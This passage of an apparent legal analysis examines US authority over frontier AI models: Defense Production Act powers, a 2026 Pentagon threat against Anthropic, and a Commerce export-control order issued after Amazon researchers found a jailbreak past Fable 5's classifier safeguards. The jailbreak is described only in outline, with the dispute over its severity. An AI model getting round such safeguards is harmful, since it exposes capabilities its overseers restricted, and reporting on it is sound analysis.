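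Section 101(b) bars the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significantly dislocating that market. This language suits a material like copper better than an AI model, because public use of a model leaves no less of it for the Navy, although the chips that run it are in short supply. The government might argue that the restriction does not apply because remote access is a service and section 101(b) covers only a "material". But it seems unlikely that Congress meant to protect the civilian market in goods and not the market in services.

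There is a more basic difficulty. Allocation moves supplies towards defence. If officials want to delay a model because the public might misuse it, keeping it from the public does not give the armed forces any more of it. An order to withdraw a model would have the same weakness, and would disrupt existing customers as well. There is also little practice for the government to cite. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose work Rozenshtein draws on, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. (They did use it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.)

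### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing section 101 on an AI developer in February 2026. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted those limits removed. On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), unnamed people familiar with the meeting described a threat to use the Act to obtain the software without Anthropic's consent.

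Hegseth issued no formal order under the Act that week, so nobody outside the government can say exactly what one would have compelled. Rozenshtein assumed that Hegseth had Title I in mind and considered two possible orders. The milder one would require Anthropic to supply the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, and the other would require it to retrain Claude to remove restraints built into the model.

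For both versions, the main question was whether the government was asking for an existing product or a new one. Some agencies have claimed the Act can force a company to make things it does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and did not. The major questions doctrine supports the same conclusion.

On the milder demand, the government could argue that a model with the same weights and abilities is the same product, and that the president may allocate services on whatever "conditions" he chooses. Anthropic could argue that its usage rules are part of the service, and that it sells Claude to nobody without them. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied the Act's application to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government.

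Rozenshtein was more doubtful about forced retraining, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could argue from the Act's text, which defines "services" to include the development of critical technology items. Against that, he pointed to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, ruling that Congress had chosen not to confer the power. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute about court orders, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position. Rozenshtein still thought a court might be unwilling to make a company build something at odds with its own product.

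Some experts said such a use would be unprecedented and could bring legal challenges, Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Their warning mattered more than usual because the Act needed renewal by Congress within months.

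Bullock expected that Anthropic would comply with an order under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. But Lawfare reported that by Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to use it more freely. Neither version of its demand involved safety testing or a delayed release. But the question of whether a product is existing or new would also arise if the government tried to compel submission of a model under section 101. A finished but unreleased model exists, though nobody can buy it. CAISI's testers often receive a version with reduced safeguards, which may already exist as an internal research tool or may have to be specially trained. The government would have a fair argument for compelling submission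 of the finished model. If it demanded a version that required extra training, the demand would resemble the forced retraining that Rozenshtein doubted a court would uphold.

### Section 708: agreements between competitors

Section 708 cannot compel compliance with any of the five demands, but it could strengthen a voluntary scheme. If the leading developers agreed among themselves to hold every new model for 30 days of government testing, a customer or smaller rival might sue them under antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to restrict supply by agreement. Section 708 lets the president invite companies to make such an agreement, and a company that keeps to its approved terms has a defence against an antitrust claim. During the pandemic, the government used the section to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. A developer could still decline to join and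 release its models as before.

The president must first find that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to Hegseth about munitions and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The White House has not announced a similar agreement on testing AI models.

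### When the Act expires

Congress has always given the Act an end date, which is currently 11 December 2026. The Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (Congressional Record, 2026) moved that date from 30 September. Trump signed the extension on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

Most federal funding runs out on the same day. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that by 3 December the White House budget office was preparing for another temporary funding law, to last until 31 March 2027. Congress could extend the Act again through that law, as it did in September, or through the annual defence bill, as it did in December 2025. Longer renewals have had less success. Palmer (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which a House member proposed in June,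 would have extended the Act to September 2031, but in September Congress extended it by only ten weeks.

The Defense Production Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In a lapse, the president would lose the priority and allocation powers of section 101 (apart from a separate provision on energy supplies). Four provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One is section 708, so approved agreements between developers would remain possible. The others limit the president's powers, protect companies that obey orders from liability, and provide for the review of foreign investments.

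It is less clear whether section 705 would outlast the rest of the Act. It is not among the four exceptions, but under its own terms it lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The two rules are consistent if officials may use those two years to finish what they began, for example by checking whether a company had obeyed an earlier order. A new reporting programme would be much harder to justify in that period, because the information must serve the administration or enforcement of the Act, and most of the Act would no longer be in force.

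If the Act lapsed, the president would still have a very similar power under a separate provision on the armed forces, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*. Its wording is almost the same as section 705's, and it lets him demand reports and inspect property, but only to administer certain chapters on the defence industrial base. Those chapters might support questions to companies that supply AI to the Pentagon. They would be a poor basis for a general reporting duty on frontier developers, because the government could no longer rely on the Act's wide definition of national defence.

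## What did the Commerce Department order Anthropic to do in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The executive branch relied on export-control law to impose this requirement, not the Defense Production Act. The letter was private, and most of what the public knows about its wording comes from journalists and lawyers.

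### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the limited-release programme it had started in April. A user who got completely past Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos, so a jailbreak of Fable could be serious.

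The launch should not have surprised the government. Anthropic had notified officials several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic also said it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release.

But officials had begun to distrust Anthropic over who was getting Mythos. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on a Washington Post report, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive the model, and the government approved it. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government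 asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If so, some officials already wanted the controls when they learned of the jailbreak.

### From a phone call to a letter

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak and told Anthropic about it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

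Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official said the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, but Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes.

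Anthropic kept the models running, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In its main sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He warned of civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

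A BIS notice of this kind to a single company is called an is-informed letter, and it takes effect at once, without rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a provision of the EAR on goods, software or technology that might end up with military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this could happen with the two models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported. He apparently did not explain what evidence had led them to that view. (Whether either provision reaches customers who use a model over the internet is a separate and disputed question.)

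### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

In export-control law, the term "foreign person" covers companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Under the letter, Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve a bank in London, a student in Ohio on a visa, or a French engineer at its headquarters.

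A company can use internet addresses to make a fair guess at where its users are. That would have helped with the bank, but it would not have identified the student. Many customers are businesses that buy access for their staff, so Anthropic would also have had to know each employee's nationality. It might have built a system to check, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Each mistake could have violated the order. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everybody, while its other models stayed online.

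As reported, the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States. But officials had spent the day asking the company to take the models down altogether, and the licence requirement led it to do so within five hours.

The order also barred some of the people who might have repaired the safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls could keep Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the models they needed to fix.

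### What had Amazon found?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's account on X the next day. He said a partner trusted by both sides had shown a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once the company patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Rozenshtein notes that Sacks described the result of the jailbreak as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause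 access.

Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, had found the same flaws as Fable. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but Anthropic said every model it tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

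Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but they are more specific than anything the government has published. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. On 14 June more than a hundred technology and security executives asked for an end to the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Most of them had presumably not seen Amazon's report.

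The government could accept Anthropic's test results and still be worried. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a similar threat because none was as capable as Mythos. The official was comparing the models' abilities without safeguards, while Anthropic was comparing the results of this one technique. Weaker models could match Fable on these flaws, but none of them had Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards. If the technique could be extended to harder tasks, the danger would be much greater than the flaws in the report suggest. Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a margin of safety. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious Amazon's findings were, but there is much less evidence on whether someone could have extended the technique.

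Officials also gave reasons that did not depend on a fix. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. A better classifier would have met Sacks's condition but not this official's.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such analysis was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His account is somewhat hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported findings. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials could still have thought that strong safeguards were not enough for a model of this kind.

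### The House letter of 18 June

Six days after the order, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a response by 26 June. In their letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked him to confirm which legal provisions he had used. They had worked out the likely answer from public accounts and conversations with experts.

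They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, who had done the technical tests, and whether models that remained on sale had the same capability. They wanted to know when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether the company had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to restore access, who would decide, and whether other developers would get similar letters.

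One of the members' questions was whether Commerce had followed ECRA's procedure for identifying emerging technologies, which includes an interagency process and public notice. Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from other departments. This only partly answered the question, because the process for identifying a technology is different from the process for granting a licence.

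### How access came back

Herrera and Nolan reported that senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. By Thursday the two sides were discussing a more achievable plan to develop a shared method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak was.

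Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and those requests then go to an older model.

Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which ended the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He could change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because Commerce could name everyone who would receive it.

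On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. According to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, he wrote that the company had agreed to do the following:

- look for security risks in the models and address them;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
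- tell the government about any malicious activity.

The last item is a commitment to report malicious activity, but the published wording does not define that term or set a deadline for reporting. The terms do not expressly mention testing. Work on "releases" could include testing, but the details of what Anthropic agreed to remain undisclosed, as *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out.

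In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before broad release. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government. Anthropic already gave CAISI early access under its 2024 agreement, so the early-access promise expands an existing practice. It is unclear whether Lutnick regards these public promises as part of the deal.

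Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. The letter "reserves the right" to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if "circumstances change", Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Spencer Fane found no criteria for reimposing the controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. If Anthropic gave the government no early access to its next model, Lutnick could say that circumstances had changed and would not need to prove a breach. By 2 September he seemed satisfied, telling Axios that the company had "done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

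### What kind of order was it?

Legally, Commerce required a licence for certain transfers of two models that were already on the market. Rozenshtein describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls over access to an AI model. The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

Anthropic had launched both models without needing permission, so the order was not preclearance. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He blurred the distinction, because he was approving the return of a product he had restricted himself. The withdrawal of the controls left no general rule requiring Anthropic or anyone else to get approval before releasing their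 next model.

The order did not compel submission either. The reported text of the 12 June letter did not require Anthropic to hand over a model, run a test or answer questions, and the company could have complied indefinitely by leaving both models switched off. CAISI did test the new safeguards while the controls were in force, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to cooperate.

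## Does export-control law reach the use of a model over the internet?

Export-control law probably covers a model's weights and may cover some of its answers. It is much less clear that the current rules cover ordinary use of a model over the internet, which the June order against Anthropic mainly stopped. No court has decided the point. BIS can also rewrite its rules faster than most agencies, so developers can rely only so much on the current wording.

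### The two authorities in the letter

Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited a section of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), and a section of the EAR, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22.

The ECRA section, as codified, requires the Commerce secretary to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which fairly describes an is-informed letter. Under subsection (a), the president leads an interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

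On the most natural reading, officials have to identify a technology before they can control it, even for a short time. BIS has a name for what it identifies this way, "Section 1758 technology", as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies*. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the letter arrived, and there is no public record of a comment period on it or on models like it. (In 2018 BIS did invite comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but it was asking which of them it should identify.)

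The developer's reading is stronger, because the words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" apply to every control in the sentence, including the interim ones. Commerce's best answer relies on the word "interim". Congress presumably wanted interim controls to have some effect, and a control that had to wait for months of public comment would be little use in an emergency. But interim controls would still be useful under the developer's reading, because they could fill the gap between identifying a technology and writing a full regulation for it.

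Commerce would not need to win that argument if the second authority were enough by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of an item if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in one of the listed countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies to any item subject to the EAR, which covers most American software and technology, so it did not matter that neither of Anthropic's models was on BIS's control list.

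It is harder to explain how a rule about those countries can support a ban on every foreign person in the world, including a bank in London that is not part of Chinese military intelligence. The government would point out that the rule also covers the risk of "diversion", and that people can easily pass on access to an online model. A customer in London could share a password, resell the service or turn out to be a front company. If BIS had restricted only accounts registered in China, it might have stopped hardly anyone.

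That argument supports a control that extends well beyond the listed countries, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "specific". The government would have to say that the exports were specific because the letter named two models. Earlier letters were much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented and notes that Commerce has often used such letters to require licences for selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The diversion argument is also weakest for some of the people the order shut out, such as Anthropic's French or Canadian engineers, whom the company had hired and could supervise.

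The rule also defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of a military-intelligence body. Finding a security flaw in a hospital's software would not count unless it was connected to such an item. The government would do better to rely on the separate language about military-intelligence *users*, such as Russia's GRU, which does not require a link to a military item.

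ECRA's statement of purposes supports both sides. One purpose is to keep items from people who want to disrupt critical infrastructure, and a model that is very good at hacking falls well within that concern. But the statement also allows controls "only to the extent necessary" and only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy (U.S. Code, 2021).

A more basic limit is that both authorities let Commerce control only the export of an "item", which ECRA defines as a commodity, software or technology. Applying them to Fable therefore requires identifying what Anthropic was exporting when a foreigner used the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the regulations make clear how to treat a file or a dataset, but that a model that responds in real time fits their categories awkwardly. The candidates are the weights,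 the answers, and access to the running model.

### The weights

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A developer that copies them to a data centre in Ireland has exported them, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner".

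The deemed-export rule may apply when a developer shows a model's weights to a foreign engineer in California. The rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people write and read), "but not object code" (the version that the computer runs). A developer could argue that weights are like object code, because a computer uses them and people cannot usefully read them, and that its foreign engineers therefore need no licence. That argument is probably wrong, because ECRA defines technology to include information necessary for the production or use of an item, and nobody can run a model without its weights.

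The EAR also exclude software and technology that are already public. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a summer 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, says this exception, § 734.7, gives Anthropic "a plausible out". That seems to overstate Anthropic's case, because selling the use of software is different from publishing it. Anyone could use Fable before the order, but nobody outside the company and its suppliers could obtain the model itself.

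The exception for published software matters far more to a developer that releases its weights openly. Once the weights are public, they fall outside the EAR and an is-informed letter could not control them, so BIS would have to act before publication. BIS could argue that the weights were still private at that point, while the developer would reply that the exception should protect the act of publishing them.

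A control on weights alone would have left most of Anthropic's customers untouched, since the weights never leave the company's servers.

### The answers

A model's answer leaves the server, and it may be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using certain items, including some cyberattack tools. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the rules "arguably" extend to some of what a model writes. An engineer would need a licence to email the design of a controlled hacking tool to someone in Moscow. If Mythos sent the same design to a user there, the company would have trouble explaining why that was not an export.

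This theory applies to each answer separately. Most of what a model writes is plainly outside it, including legal summaries, recipes and nearly all computer code. Some dangerous material is also outside it, because information that is already public is not subject to the EAR. Anthropic said the flaws Fable had found were already known. If their details had been published, a list of them would not have needed a licence.

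The government could still defend a complete ban as a precaution by arguing that nobody can sort the dangerous answers from the harmless ones quickly enough. Rozenshtein notes that this defence depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that Commerce's letter required a licence for the two models without mentioning their answers or saying which controlled items those answers might help somebody build. A court would normally judge the order as Commerce wrote it.

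### Access to the running model

Most customers buy remote access. A company that runs a model for a customer is providing a service, not a commodity, software or technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

The government would therefore have to show that using a model amounts to receiving it. For a user inside the United States, it would have to show a "release" of technology or source code. Under *Release*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when the two sides exchange either one in speech or writing. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one, because either can happen without revealing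 anything.

ECRA can reach some services even when nothing is exported. It requires the president to control certain activities by Americans, wherever they are, that support foreign military intelligence, chemical or biological weapons, or a few other listed dangers. In a 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, BIS clarified that the licence requirements for these activities apply even when the item involved is not subject to the EAR. If BIS learned that a Chinese military-intelligence unit was using an American model, it would have a good case for making the developer stop providing it, whether or not answering a prompt is an export.

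ECRA lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a service that "may support" the development of a biological weapon. The wording is broad, and cyberattacks are not on that part of the list, so this power might matter more for a model with dangerous biological skills than it did for Fable. The reported text of the June letter refers to exporting, re-exporting and transferring the models, so Commerce does not appear to have used this power.

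### A student in Ohio

Suppose a French student attending university in Ohio on a visa pastes the code of a website's login page into Fable and asks what is wrong with it. Servers in Virginia send back an explanation of the flaw and corrected code. Did the June letter require Anthropic to have a licence to answer her?

1. The student is a foreign person, because she is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.
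2. The answer travelled from Virginia to Ohio, so nothing left the country. Anthropic can have made an export only if it made a deemed export.
3. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. The student saw no weights, no description of the model's architecture and none of the code that runs it. On the ordinary meaning of "reveals", Anthropic did not release the model to her.
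4. She did receive some source code, namely the corrected login page. But the letter required a licence for Fable and Mythos, and a login page is neither.
5. Even if the answer did count as a release of the model, it would be a deemed export to France, which is not one of the countries in § 744.22. The government would have to show a risk that the model would somehow reach military intelligence in one of those countries through her.

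The government loses at the third step unless it can stretch the meaning of "release", and it has a further problem at the fifth.

If she goes home to Lyon for the summer and asks the same question, the second step changes. The answer now crosses the border, so the government no longer needs the deemed-export rule, but it still has to identify an item that Anthropic sent abroad, and Anthropic sent only the answer. The object-code exclusion also stops mattering, since it applies only to deemed exports. If Fable had written her a finished program in object code, sending it to Lyon would have been an export of that program, though not of Fable, while sending it to Ohio would not have been an export at all.

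### Copying a model through its answers

The government's best reply is that a user can obtain much of a model's value without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which gives the second model many of the first one's abilities. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories do this, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, so the company could not easily deny the danger. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it this way, although the report had a single source and Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

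On this view, a long series of answers is a written exchange that gradually reveals the technology. The essay responds with the example of object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model from its answers should not make those answers a release.

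That comparison is good but incomplete, because the regulation expressly excludes object code and has no such exclusion for distillation. A court could accept that a laboratory that has drawn ten million answers from a model has, in some meaningful sense, received its technology. The main weakness in the government's reply is that it would justify limits on bulk use, checks on large customers and a ban on particular laboratories, but would not make one student's question about a login page an export of Fable.

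In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive for a different reason. She writes that export controls have always covered intangible technology, so the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a good reason to act quickly when there is a deemed export to stop, but it assumes that there is one, which is the main question.

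Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", and the essay calls it "novel and uncertain". But he also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, and he mainly supported the theories about weights and answers. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, whose wording weakened the theory about answers. That leaves the theory about weights as the strongest part of his case, but hardly any customers had access to the weights.

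The government's reading would also reach well beyond AI models. If a foreigner who uses software over the internet has received that software, then every American company that runs a search engine or a tax program for foreigners is exporting it. Few of these companies would need a licence today, but BIS could require one by letter. A judge might well invoke the major questions doctrine to reject a reading that gives one bureau so much power over the internet.

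BIS could strengthen its legal position by amending the EAR to cover remote access to specified models. It would not have to take public comments first, though it would have to notify two congressional committees. The dispute would then be about whether ECRA allows the new definition, whereas at present the agency's own rules also weaken the government's case. Under ECRA, an export "includes" certain acts, and that wording may leave room for others.

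### The Diffusion Rule and the Remote Access Security Act

The government has openly tried to bring models under export control once before. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It mostly concerned where American companies could send advanced chips, but it also put the weights of certain models on the control list for the first time. The entry covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's reporting requirement used. It treated weights as technology, which somewhat supports the view that a foreign engineer's access to them is a deemed export.

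The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". The list therefore had no entry for weights when Fable appeared. If the rule had survived, Commerce could have used it to control sending the weights abroad, but not ordinary use of the model, because a customer who only sends prompts does not receive the weights.

Congress has considered that second problem. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. Its sponsors were mainly worried about chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced Nvidia chip may be able to rent time on one in somebody else's data centre, and since the chip never moves, there may be no export. The bill would let Commerce require a licence for such use. In the Congressional Research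 Service summary reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access includes a foreign person's access through a network connection to an item subject to US jurisdiction. If a model's weights are such an item, this language could plausibly cover a foreigner's prompts.

A challenger would argue that the House would not have passed the bill if Commerce already had the power. Rozenshtein also infers that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to software used online. The bill's passage helps show how people in the field understood the law in January. It is weaker evidence of what ECRA means, since Congress passed that statute in 2018 and one chamber of a later Congress cannot change it. Legislators also sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about existing law. According to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, the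 bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, as was a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025.

### Why nobody has won or lost this argument in court

Because ECRA exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, a company cannot ask a court to set aside an is-informed letter as arbitrary, even if Commerce gave no reasons. Nor can it rely directly on *Loper Bright*, which rests on that Act's review provisions. The public comment requirement in § 4817 still applies because it comes from ECRA itself, but the company would still need a way to enforce it.

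The company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its statute, but the second argument is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such a claim succeeds only if an agency has exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition, so showing that Commerce misread the word "release" might not be enough.

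ECRA contains one prohibition that a challenger might use. It bars Commerce from controlling anything that the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts from control, and that Act exempts "informational materials". ECRA imports this limit by cross-reference in two places, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as one that the EAR lack. If a model's answers are informational materials, a challenger would have the specific prohibition that courts look for. But the protection has exceptions, and nobody knows whether it covers text that a machine writes on request.

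The other way to get a ruling is to disobey and wait for the government to act. Commerce must offer a formal hearing before it can impose a civil penalty, and the company could argue there that it had exported nothing. Few companies would take the risk. The civil penalty for each violation is up to $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce treated each foreign user as one violation, a company with 10,000 foreign users could face $3 billion in penalties. Commerce can also take away the company's right to export. Anyone who breaks the rules willfully faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. An honest mistake about the law might defeat a criminal charge, but the provision on civil penalties does not mention intent.

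Legion LegalTech filed the only lawsuit over the June order, in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion makes litigation technology and had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Legion also complained about how losing access had affected its staff in Canada. Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and the sanctions statute allow, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

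The court in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* might have answered several of the questions in this section. But Commerce lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access was restored, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion might have been able to continue, because courts sometimes decide a case after the government has withdrawn the disputed order if the government could easily issue it again, and Lutnick had kept the power to do that. But Legion had little reason to pay for further litigation once it had its product back.

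### Could Commerce make testing a condition of a licence?

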